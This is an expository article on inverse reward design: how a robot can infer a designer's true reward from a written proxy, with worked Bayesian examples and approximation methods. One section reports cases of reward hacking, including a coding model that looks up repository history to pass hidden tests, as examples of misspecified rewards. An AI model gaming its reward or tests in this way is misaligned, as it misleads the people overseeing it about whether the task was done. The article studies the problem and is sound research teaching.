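# Inverse reward design and communicating a robot's objective across many situations

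## What is a robot's objective, and why is it hard to convey?

A robot's objective is the quantity that its planning or learning software maximises. "Robot" in this literature means any artificial agent, including software. Engineers usually express the objective as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the robot does. They write the rule with certain situations in mind, but the robot later works in others, where the same rule can favour behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as evidence about what its designer wants, and infer which reward functions the designer might have meant. Related research studies the reverse problem of how a robot can show people what it is optimising, so that they can predict its behaviour in situations they have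 not seen.

### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual formal model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states the robot can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (the dynamics), a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The model also needs a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states. The states, actions, dynamics and starting state, without the reward, make up the *environment*.

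A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. A robot following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning means finding a good policy from experience.

Environments can differ in their layout, in what moves around in them, or only in where the robot starts. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines a self-driving car's environment to include the lanes, the paths of the other cars and the car's starting state. Two identical stretches of road are therefore different environments if the car starts in the left lane on one and the right lane on the other. The starting state matters because it determines which trajectories are open to the robot, and so which choices it has to make.

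Most of the work on inferring rewards assumes a *linear* reward. For a trajectory $\xi$,

$$R(\xi; w) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots = w^\top \phi(\xi).$$

The numbers $\phi_i(\xi)$ are *feature counts*, the totals of each measured quantity along the trajectory, such as steps taken or grass cells crossed. The weights $w_i$ set how much each unit is worth, and their ratios set the rates of exchange, such as how many extra steps the robot should take to spare one cell of grass. Huang and colleagues point out that the linear form does not lose generality, because a feature can be as complicated as one likes. The difficulty then lies in choosing the features, because a designer cannot put a weight on something that nobody thought to measure.

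The reward depends on a trajectory only through its feature counts, so two behaviours with the same counts earn the same reward whatever the weights are. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the weight vector has length at most 1, and the expected feature counts of two policies are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, then their expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$. A robot can therefore do nearly as well as an expert by matching the expert's counts, without learning the right weights. But those counts are specific to the environment where the expert produced them. In a new environment, the robot has no expert counts to match, so it needs the weights.

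### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a park, either on a path around the lawn or straight over the grass. Each step has weight −1. The weight on a grass cell is unknown, but it might be −1 (a mild dislike) or −3 (a strong one). There are two such parks, one with a short detour and one with a long detour.

| Park | Route | Steps | Grass cells | Reward if grass is −1 | Reward if grass is −3 |
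|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | Path | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Short detour | Lawn | 6 | 4 | −10 | −18 |
| Long detour | Path | 14 | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Long detour | Lawn | 6 | 4 | −10 | −18 |

In the park with the short detour, both rewards send the robot along the path. So does every other grass weight below −0.5, which means infinitely many rewards produce the same behaviour. In the park with the long detour, the threshold drops to −2, so a robot with the mild weight cuts across the grass while a robot with the strong weight still walks around it. Someone who tested both robots only in the first park would find no difference between them. If the robot starts where no sensible route crosses the grass, its behaviour gives no information about the grass weight.

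*Regret* measures what such a confusion costs. Call the reward that captures what the designer wants in every environment the *true reward*, with weights $w^*$. If the robot acts on some other weights $\hat{w}$ in environment $E$, its regret is

$$\max_{\xi}\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;-\; w^{*\top}\phi(\xi_{\hat{w}}),$$

where $\xi_{\hat{w}}$ is the trajectory that looks best under $\hat{w}$. If the true grass weight is −3 and the robot acts on −1, its regret is 0 in the park with the short detour and 4 in the other (−14 for the path against −18 for the lawn). *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) accordingly writes regret as a function of the weights the robot uses, the true weights and the environment. The same error in the weights can be free in one place and expensive in the next.

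Some ambiguity about the reward is always harmless. Doubling all the weights, for example, leaves the ranking of routes unchanged in every park. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a learner often does not need to identify the reward uniquely, since all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. Separate theorems address how many environments it takes to remove the harmful ambiguity.

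### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues motivate IRL with the example of a robot that must drive across a city as fast as possible and can learn only from an expert's routes. If the robot copies actions, such as turning right at a particular junction, it has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. But if it infers that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

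As in the parks example, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. IRL methods therefore need a further principle for comparing the candidate rewards. Maximum-margin methods look for reward weights under which the expert outperforms the alternative policies by as much as possible. Bayesian IRL, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, assigns a probability to every candidate instead of choosing one.

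The Bayesian method needs a *hypothesis space*, the set of rewards that the learner considers possible, and a *prior*, the probability of each before any evidence comes in. It also needs an *observation model*, or likelihood: the probability of the observed behaviour if a given candidate were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(w \mid \xi, E) \;\propto\; P(\xi \mid w, E)\, P(w).$$

The *posterior* is the probability of each candidate after the learner has taken the evidence into account. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the prior needs care, because it determines which candidate is most probable when the behaviour fits several equally well.

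For the observation model one could assume that people always choose the best trajectory. Then a single slip by the demonstrator would eliminate the true reward for good. Most authors prefer a *noisily rational* person, who makes better choices more often than worse ones:

$$P(\xi \mid w, E) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\phi(\xi)\right)}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\phi(\xi')\right)}.$$

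The denominator is the *normalising constant*. It adds up the scores of all the trajectories the person could have chosen, so that the probabilities sum to one. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ says how nearly optimal the person is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she settles on the best option. The exponential form has a justification beyond convenience. Of all the distributions over trajectories that reproduce the expert's average feature counts, it is the one with the highest entropy, which means that it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. (That is exact when actions have certain outcomes; in a random environment the formula needs an extra factor for the transition probabilities.)

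In the park with the short detour, suppose the grass weight is 0, −1 or −3, each with prior probability one third. A person with $\beta = 1$ takes the path around the grass. She would do so with probability 0.12 if she did not mind grass, 0.88 if she minded it mildly, and almost 1 if she minded it strongly. Bayes' rule gives posteriors of about 6, 44 and 50 per cent. This one walk nearly rules out indifference but barely distinguishes mild dislike from strong dislike. If she also takes the path in the park with the long detour, the probability of strong dislike rises to about 98 per cent. A careless walker's choices are much weaker evidence. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first walk gives posteriors of 26, 32 and 42 per cent.

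The example also shows that doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Unless the modeller fixes either $\beta$ or the scale of the weights, no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish a person who cares a great deal from one who chooses carefully. $\beta$ also doesn't cover every kind of human error. It describes mistakes that become rarer the more reward they lose. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the example of a person who grips a mug in the most comfortable way and then has to grip it again to put it on the shelf. This error is systematic because it comes from short-sightedness, and a learner that treats it as random noise may draw the wrong conclusion about what the person values.

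### Side effects and reward hacking

Inferring a reward is very uncertain, but writing down the correct one is also hard. A designer writes a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the correct one, for a *training environment*, the one she has in mind or can test in. The robot must then act in a *test environment*, which may contain things she never considered.

A *negative side effect* comes from something the proxy leaves out. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer who expects lawns and dirt paths rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot meets lava, for which her reward has no sensible value, and drives into it. Every route in the training environment crosses zero lava cells, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and can take any value without changing the robot's behaviour. Even thorough testing in that environment could not have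 exposed the mistake.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent raises the quantity that the proxy measures without serving the goal that quantity stood in for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles to gather points and never finishes the race. Newer examples come mostly from software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes training tasks in which a model must repair a fault in a code repository and earns its reward when hidden tests pass. If the repository still holds history from after the fault was repaired, the model can look up the repair. The reward is the same with or without that history, but passing the tests is a decent proxy for repairing the fault only when the history is absent. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to misspecification of the task, not to a flaw in the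 learning algorithm.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a verbal tic in the company's models to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only under that setting, yet during training the use of these words rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the setting.

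OpenAI does not call this reward hacking. Rogero (2026) does in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which defines the term broadly as an AI pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy because it scores well on a proxy. Unlike the planner in the lava example, which still computes what its reward recommends in a new environment, OpenAI's models carried a trained habit into conversations where the reward did not apply. In both cases, the designer judged the reward by the situations she had in mind.

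Experts write faulty rewards even for toy problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of time steps it spends not hungry. Of these experts, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to grade each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm maximises the sum over time. For instance, if "hungry but not thirsty" earns as much reward as a well-fed state, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. In addition, 68 per cent overfitted their reward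 to the algorithm or settings they had chosen.

The grid's artificiality makes the result more worrying, because these designers could see the whole environment. Booth and colleagues take their findings as support for inverse reward design's view that a written reward is an observation about the goal. That seems right, though a proxy that already fails in its training environment is harder to interpret as evidence than one that fails only elsewhere.

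### From person to robot, and from robot to person

Dragan models communication in both directions, from person to robot and from robot to person, as a single game in which each has a reward function and may not know the other's. The robot can learn about the person's reward function from a demonstration, a physical correction, an order, or a written reward. Bayes' rule applies to all of these, but each needs its own observation model, because people write a reward by a different process from the one they use to walk across a park.

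A person infers a robot's objective from what the robot does. Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that needs to change lanes and brakes suddenly to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car values safety far above speed will expect this, but others may be frightened. Passengers learn slowly from ordinary driving, because on an empty highway the car keeps its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between speed and distance from other cars. They learn that trade-off at once if they see the car speed up and cut in front of another. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a training phase in which the robot shows its behaviour in environments chosen to be informative. Without knowing the exact weights, a passenger with a qualitative sense of the trade-offs can anticipate the braking.

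The same mathematics applies whether a robot is learning a person's objective or teaching a person its own, but the difficulty is different. When the robot learns, its inference can be as precise as its computers allow, but the person cannot state exactly what she wants. A robot that teaches already has the weights that define its objective, but its pupil, watching from the passenger seat of a robot car, cannot reliably tell an optimal manoeuvre from a slightly worse one.

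## How can a robot infer the true reward from the one it was given?

To infer the true reward from the written one, a robot needs a model of how designers choose what reward to write. The model used in inverse reward design (IRD) grew out of the question of why animals evolved to find certain things rewarding.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put that question in terms of reinforcement learning. Their agent can have any reward function from a given set. It spends its life in a randomly selected environment, learning to collect as much reward as it can, and a *fitness function* scores its whole history. The optimal reward function gives the highest expected fitness over the environments the agent might face.

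The best reward to give an agent can differ from the fitness it is judged by. Singh and colleagues showed this in the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues later gave their experts. They measured fitness as the time the agent spent not hungry, and compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised thirst, even though thirst is not part of fitness, and so did every other reward that beat the best reward based on hunger alone. The agent learns slowly and has a limited life, so a small penalty for thirst helps it learn that it must drink before it can eat. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the same choice for a designer, who judges the agent by one reward and can make up for its limited computing power by giving it another.

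Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep this structure but make the designer the limited party. They define a *reward design problem* as a tuple

$$\langle r^*,\; \tilde{E},\; \tilde{\mathcal{R}},\; \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{E}) \rangle.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde{E}$ the training environment, and $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ the set of proxies the designer could write. The last element is an agent model, which gives the probability the designer assigns to each trajectory for a robot with proxy $\tilde{r}$ in $\tilde{E}$. Her task is to pick the proxy whose trajectories score highest under $r^*$, but she may fail to do so.

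Recent versions of the problem are meant for software that writes reward functions. In *RDA* (2026), the input is an instruction in text, video or some other form. The goal is to find the reward function that trains the highest-scoring policy, according to a score function that compares the policy's behaviour with the instruction. The score function replaces the true reward in this definition, and it can also be wrong.

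### Inverting the problem

An *inverse reward design problem* starts from the other end:

$$\langle \mathcal{R},\; \tilde{E},\; \tilde{\mathcal{R}},\; \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{E}),\; \tilde{r} \rangle.$$

The robot knows the proxy $\tilde{r}$ that the designer wrote. It does not know the true reward $r^*$, but it has a space $\mathcal{R}$ of hypotheses about it. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described this as a game with two turns. The designer sees the training environment and writes a proxy. The robot then enters an environment that she cannot foresee and tries to earn as much true reward as possible.

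The assumption that connects the proxy to the true reward is that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts that a robot with proxy weights $\tilde w$ would produce there. The observation model is then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{E}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w^*)},$$

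where the normalising constant $\tilde{Z}(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. (It is hard to compute, since each of those proxies poses a planning problem of its own.) The rationality parameter $\beta$ now describes how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each candidate $w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{E}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w).$$

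The written weights enter these formulas only through $\tilde\phi$, the behaviour they produce in training. Two proxies that send the robot along the same training routes are therefore the same evidence, whatever their weights. This helps when a designer has added a hint like the thirst penalty, because the robot will not mistake the hint for something she values in itself. But if she writes −100 for lava, just in case, while working in a park that has none, her warning has no effect on the inference. Hadfield-Menell argued on AXRP that we should not expect a designer to have thought hard about a number that could not change anything she saw. That is fair for a default value, but it seems too strict for a number she deliberately added. She can make the penalty count by adding some lava to the training environment.

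### Three candidates and one proxy

Suppose the training environment offers two routes. Route A takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of grass, while route B takes 6 steps and crosses no grass. Neither crosses lava. Half of the possible proxies send the robot along A and half along B, and the designer's proxy sends it along B. For simplicity, a robot with a given proxy always takes the same route. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the designer instead expects a noisy robot that mostly takes good routes. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let three candidates for the true reward be equally probable beforehand, all with a step weight of −1.

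| Candidate | Grass | Lava | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of choosing a proxy that leads to B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds grass only | −2 | 0 | −8 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Minds grass and lava | −2 | −3 | −8 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Minds neither | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The probabilities in the sixth column come from comparing the two routes. For a designer who minds grass, the probability is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8})$, or about 0.88. For one who minds neither grass nor lava, it is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4})$, or about 0.12. Route B earns −6 under all three candidates, so the numerator of the observation model is the same for each. The probabilities differ only because of the normalising constant, which also depends on the route the designer passed up. A designer who didn't mind grass could have had a reward of −4 by writing a proxy that leads to A.

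The two candidates that disagree only about lava end up exactly equal, as they began, because nothing in training depended on lava and the proxy therefore contains no evidence about it. Even so, the probability that lava is bad has risen from 0.33 to 0.47, because the list contains no candidate that penalizes lava but not grass, so evidence about grass also affects the belief about lava. With such a candidate added, and all four equally probable at the start, the probability that lava is bad stays at exactly one half. A robot's beliefs about things absent from training come from its prior, including any links the prior makes between those things and the ones it has seen.

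### Reading the reward literally

A robot that takes its reward literally puts all its probability on the proxy. If the designer wrote −1 for steps, −2 for grass and 0 for lava, the robot will treat lava as ordinary ground, as the literal robots did in the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An IRD robot with the same proxy has two equally good explanations for it, so it can be cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), he presented this as a partial defence against Goodhart's law, the rule that a metric stops being a good metric once it becomes an objective. The posterior lets a robot work out where its written objective is poorly suited to its situation.

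How bad can literal optimisation get? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They prove that, for the agent to reach an acceptable level $V^\dagger$ of true reward on average, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

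The quantity $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward from maximising an irrelevant objective. The first factor is large when the agent can rarely bring about any particular outcome, because the proxy must then cover many safe outcomes. The second factor, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is larger when a single safe outcome is harder to pick out.

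The bound depends on the strong assumption that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but nothing carries over between groups. A linear reward is the opposite extreme, since a weight for grass learned in one park applies in every park. Their model also has no training environment. Given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts, so the agent has no record of where the proxy worked, which IRD would supply. That record would not help much, though, if the robot reduced its posterior to a single fixed reward and maximised it, since Marklund and colleagues intend their result to cover learned objectives as well as hand-written ones.

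Literal systems have the advantage of being easier to predict. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said that he finds Emacs, a text editor that does what he types, much easier to predict than Google, which guesses what he means. Hadfield-Menell replied that Emacs can do far fewer things, and that in complicated settings a predictable system is often predictably bad. An IRD robot is harder to predict than a literal one because its behaviour depends on a prior and an observation model as well as on what the designer wrote.

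### A written reward and a demonstration

IRL also infers a reward from something a person did. If the designer had walked route B herself, an IRL learner that knew of the same two routes and assumed the same $\beta$ would have reached the same posterior of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The posteriors match because half the proxies lead to each route. If nine in ten led to B, a designer who minds neither grass nor lava would write one of those more than half the time, and the IRD posterior would become 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. The IRL posterior would stay the same, because a walker chooses between routes regardless of how many proxies lead to each. The methods therefore differ in whether they compare the person's choice with other proxies, as IRD does, or with other routes, as IRL does. Their results can still be close, and one way to approximate IRD is to convert the proxy into imaginary demonstrations.

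A written reward also has practical advantages over demonstrations. A designer can reward a robot for something she could not do herself. The reward is also about the robot's behaviour from the start, whereas ordinary IRL learns a reward from the demonstrator's point of view. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives an example of the problem this can cause, in which a robot watches someone's morning routine, infers what they want, and tries to drink the coffee itself.

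### Pragmatic interpretation

People interpret each other's words in much the same way. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true if all of them are, but listeners usually take it to mean that some are not, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to models that explain it by two levels of Bayesian reasoning. A speaker chooses her words for their effect on an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. The real listener then reasons backwards from the words to what the speaker meant.

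Suppose a literal listener who hears "some" thinks it equally likely that all the apples are red and that only some are, while one who hears "all" is certain that all are. The speaker chooses each true sentence with probability proportional to the belief it gives the literal listener in the right answer. If all the apples are red, she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. If only some are, she always says "some". A real listener who thought both cases equally likely and then hears "some" should believe with probability $1/(1+\tfrac{1}{3})$, or 0.75, that not all the apples are red.

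In inverse reward design (IRD), the designer corresponds to the speaker and the agent model to the literal listener. The designer writes a proxy reward for a robot that will simply maximise it in the training environment, and the real robot infers what she must have wanted to have written that proxy. Choosing route B over route A is like choosing "some" over "all".

IRD assumes that the designer writes her proxy reward for a robot that will take it literally. Filan asked on AXRP what happens when she knows that the robot will interpret the proxy, since a different one might then be better. Hadfield-Menell agreed that more coordination is possible, but thought that it would show up mainly in the training environments. Designers already choose those partly to convey what they consider important, and IRD leaves this information out. For example, a designer who builds a test course full of narrow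 doorways conveys that doorways matter before she writes any reward.

### One model for many kinds of evidence

The argument about alternatives applies to much more than written rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even though the person may never have consciously listed them. To interpret the choice, a modeller must specify the *choice set*, which contains everything the person could have done, and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to robot behaviour that a reward can score.

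| Evidence | What the person chose from | Robot behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories in front of her | The one she picked |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The one she showed |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or leaving it alone | Its trajectory up to that moment, then standing still |
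| Spoken instruction | The instructions that make sense in the setting | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Written reward | The proxies she could have written | What the robot would do in the training environment |

The probability of a choice $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$, where $\psi$ is the grounding function, then has the same form in every row:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\right)}.$$

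If an option stands for several possible trajectories, their average reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person accepts an average reward within a given distance of the best possible. Of all the ways of choosing that meet this condition, the formula describes the one that spreads probability most evenly across the options. A larger distance means a smaller $\beta$. For spoken instructions, their model is equivalent to a standard model of pragmatic interpretation. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but it can infer that the person probably doesn't want that, because someone who did would have said so.

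Each row gives a likelihood for the same unknown reward, so a robot can multiply the likelihoods if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. For example, the robot might start with the three-candidate posterior and then see the designer compare two routes in a park with lava. One takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, the other takes 6 steps and avoids it, and she prefers the longer one. She would do so with probability 0.73 if she minds lava and 0.12 if she doesn't. The posterior moves from 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 to 0.14, 0.84 and 0.02, so this one comparison mostly settles whether she minds lava, which no proxy written for the lava-free park could do.

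In their test environments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information while the robot knew little, and comparisons gave more later. They also suggest that the robot learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. For example, if she hits the off switch when she could have offered a gentle correction, her choice is evidence about how badly the robot was behaving.

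### Which premises hold?

Inferring the true reward depends on the robot's model of the person. Jeon and colleagues warn that if that model is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. IRD relies on several assumptions about the designer all being true.

The robot must know the training environment. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described two things this can mean. It can be the place where engineers tested the system, such as a warehouse full of mock living rooms, in which case the company has a record of it. Or it can be the situation the designer had in mind, which the robot has to guess. A wrong guess can seriously distort the robot's inference. Suppose the robot in the three-candidate example mistakenly thinks that route B crossed a cell of lava. It will conclude that the designer accepted the lava and treat this as evidence that lava is harmless,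 even though the real training environment gave no evidence about lava. Its posterior will change from 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.09.

The designer's proxy must also produce nearly optimal behavior in the training environment. This is easier than writing a good reward for every environment, and trial and error helps, because she can keep adjusting the proxy until the robot behaves well, provided she notices when it doesn't. If she wanted route A but misjudged what her proxy would do, the correct posterior would be 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, almost the reverse of what the robot infers. The experts studied by Booth and colleagues often made that kind of mistake, even in a small grid.

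A smaller $\beta$ weakens the evidence, as it did for the careless walker: at 0.1, the posterior here is 0.35, 0.35 and 0.29. Hadfield-Menell described a similar trade-off to the Future of Life Institute, from his work on robots that let people switch them off. A robot that assumes people are more rational learns more from what they do, but it behaves badly if it overestimates their rationality, so he would rather it underestimate them. Systematic errors, like the one with the mug, need a different remedy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews results showing that reward inference can be very brittle when its model of behaviour is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and using it to learn how behaviour relates to reward. For written rewards, one could give designers tasks with a known goal and fit the observation model to the mistakes they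 make.

Another approach is to rely less on the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it as a starting point. People compare the robot's behavior under the proxy with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only where it was too high. This doesn't require a theory of how the designer arrived at her proxy, but it takes more of her time.

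The robot must know which proxies the designer could have written, as the nine-in-ten case showed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. They simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds and found that many such errors were harmless. Median regret, relative to a robot with the correct choice set, was zero for every type of error they tested, and under some conditions the good and bad effects provably cancel on average. The worst cases arose when the robot both assumed that the person had rejected an excellent option she never had and didn't know about other options she did have. In the extreme, her choice looks like the worst possible one under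 the true reward, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. They did not test written rewards, but a designer's alternatives are at least as hard to list as a shopper's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two further limits. One is that their model treats a designer's errors as independent, when real errors may have a common cause. More proxies from the same designer can therefore make a robot more confident without giving it more information. Suppose a designer writes proxies for two parks like the one in the example, and both lead to the route without grass. If the robot counts them as separate evidence, its posterior becomes 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01. But if she copied the first proxy into the second park, the posterior should stay at 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

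The other limit is that the hypothesis space must contain the true reward, or something close to it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification of faulty proxies by Pan and colleagues into misweighting errors (wrong weights on the right quantities), ontological errors (the wrong quantities) and scope errors (measurements over too narrow a range). A linear model with the right features can represent the true reward behind a misweighted proxy, but it may be unable to represent the true reward behind the other two kinds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, where probably no weighted sum of the three colours would express what the designer thinks of grass and lava. The 2026 paper avoids modelling the designer. It trains a policy against all the proxies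 that correlate well enough with the true reward, so it makes an assumption about the correlation instead of about her.

A posterior doesn't reveal when the true reward is missing from the candidates, because its probabilities sum to one over the candidates it includes. If we remove the candidate that penalises both grass and lava from the example, the other two get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Both give lava a weight of zero, so the robot becomes certain that lava is harmless, although it has never had any evidence about lava. A wider hypothesis space makes this less likely, but requires computing a normalising constant for each candidate.

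## What can be done when the likelihood cannot be computed?

In inverse reward design, the normalising constant covers every proxy the designer could have written:

$$\tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{w'}\right) dw'.$$

Here $\phi_{w'}$ is the average feature counts that a robot with proxy weights $w'$ would produce in the training environment. In the example with two routes, it could take only two values. Real problems are much larger. A designer who sets four weights on sliders with eleven positions each has 14,641 proxies to choose from, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one. With fifty features, as in some experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, even two positions per slider would give more than $10^{15}$ proxies.

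### Why the constant does not cancel

Bayes' rule has a normalising constant of its own, the total probability of the evidence over all candidate rewards. It is the same for every candidate, so a method that only compares candidates can do without it. The *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* is the standard method of this kind. It starts at some candidate $w$, proposes a nearby candidate $w'$, and computes the ratio of their posterior probabilities. It moves to $w'$ with a probability equal to that ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, the share of time it spends at each candidate approaches that candidate's posterior probability. (If some proposals are more likely than their reverse, the ratio needs a correction.)

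For inverse reward design the ratio is

$$\frac{P(w' \mid \tilde w)}{P(w \mid \tilde w)} = \frac{P(w')\,\exp(\beta\, w'^\top\tilde\phi)}{P(w)\,\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)} \cdot \frac{\tilde Z(w)}{\tilde Z(w')}.$$

The last factor does not cancel, because $\tilde Z$ depends on the candidate. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, first presented in 2006, introduced the term *doubly intractable* for a posterior whose exact computation would take infinitely many steps, each requiring an infeasible computation. The problem also arises when a robot combines several kinds of feedback, as in *MAVRL* (2026), because each kind has its own set of things the person could have done.

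Dropping the constant is unsafe. In the example with two routes, only the constant distinguished the candidates, so a robot that left it out would have learned nothing from the proxy.

A proxy's behaviour in the training environment does not depend on which candidate the robot is considering. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) therefore plans once for each proxy, stores the resulting trajectories, and reuses them for every candidate. Scoring a candidate then takes only multiplication and addition. In this method, the designer also chooses from a short list of proxies, so the normalising constant has only a few terms. But if the designer wrote the proxy freely, the robot cannot narrow the set of possible proxies afterwards.

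### Sampled proxies and imaginary demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the constant in two ways. In the sampling approach, the robot draws $N$ proxies at random, plans with each, and adds up their scores. They found that it helped to include the candidate itself as one more proxy. The formula should then be

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i),$$

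where $\phi_w$ is what the robot would do if it optimised $w$.

The published version has a bare $w^\top\phi_w$ in place of the first exponential, which is almost certainly a misprint. Because rewards can be negative, the bare term can make the normalizing constant negative too. For the candidate that penalizes grass, the bare term would be −6 while each exponential is at most 0.0025, so the robot would compute a negative "probability" unless it sampled thousands of proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) exponentiates every term in the corresponding sum.

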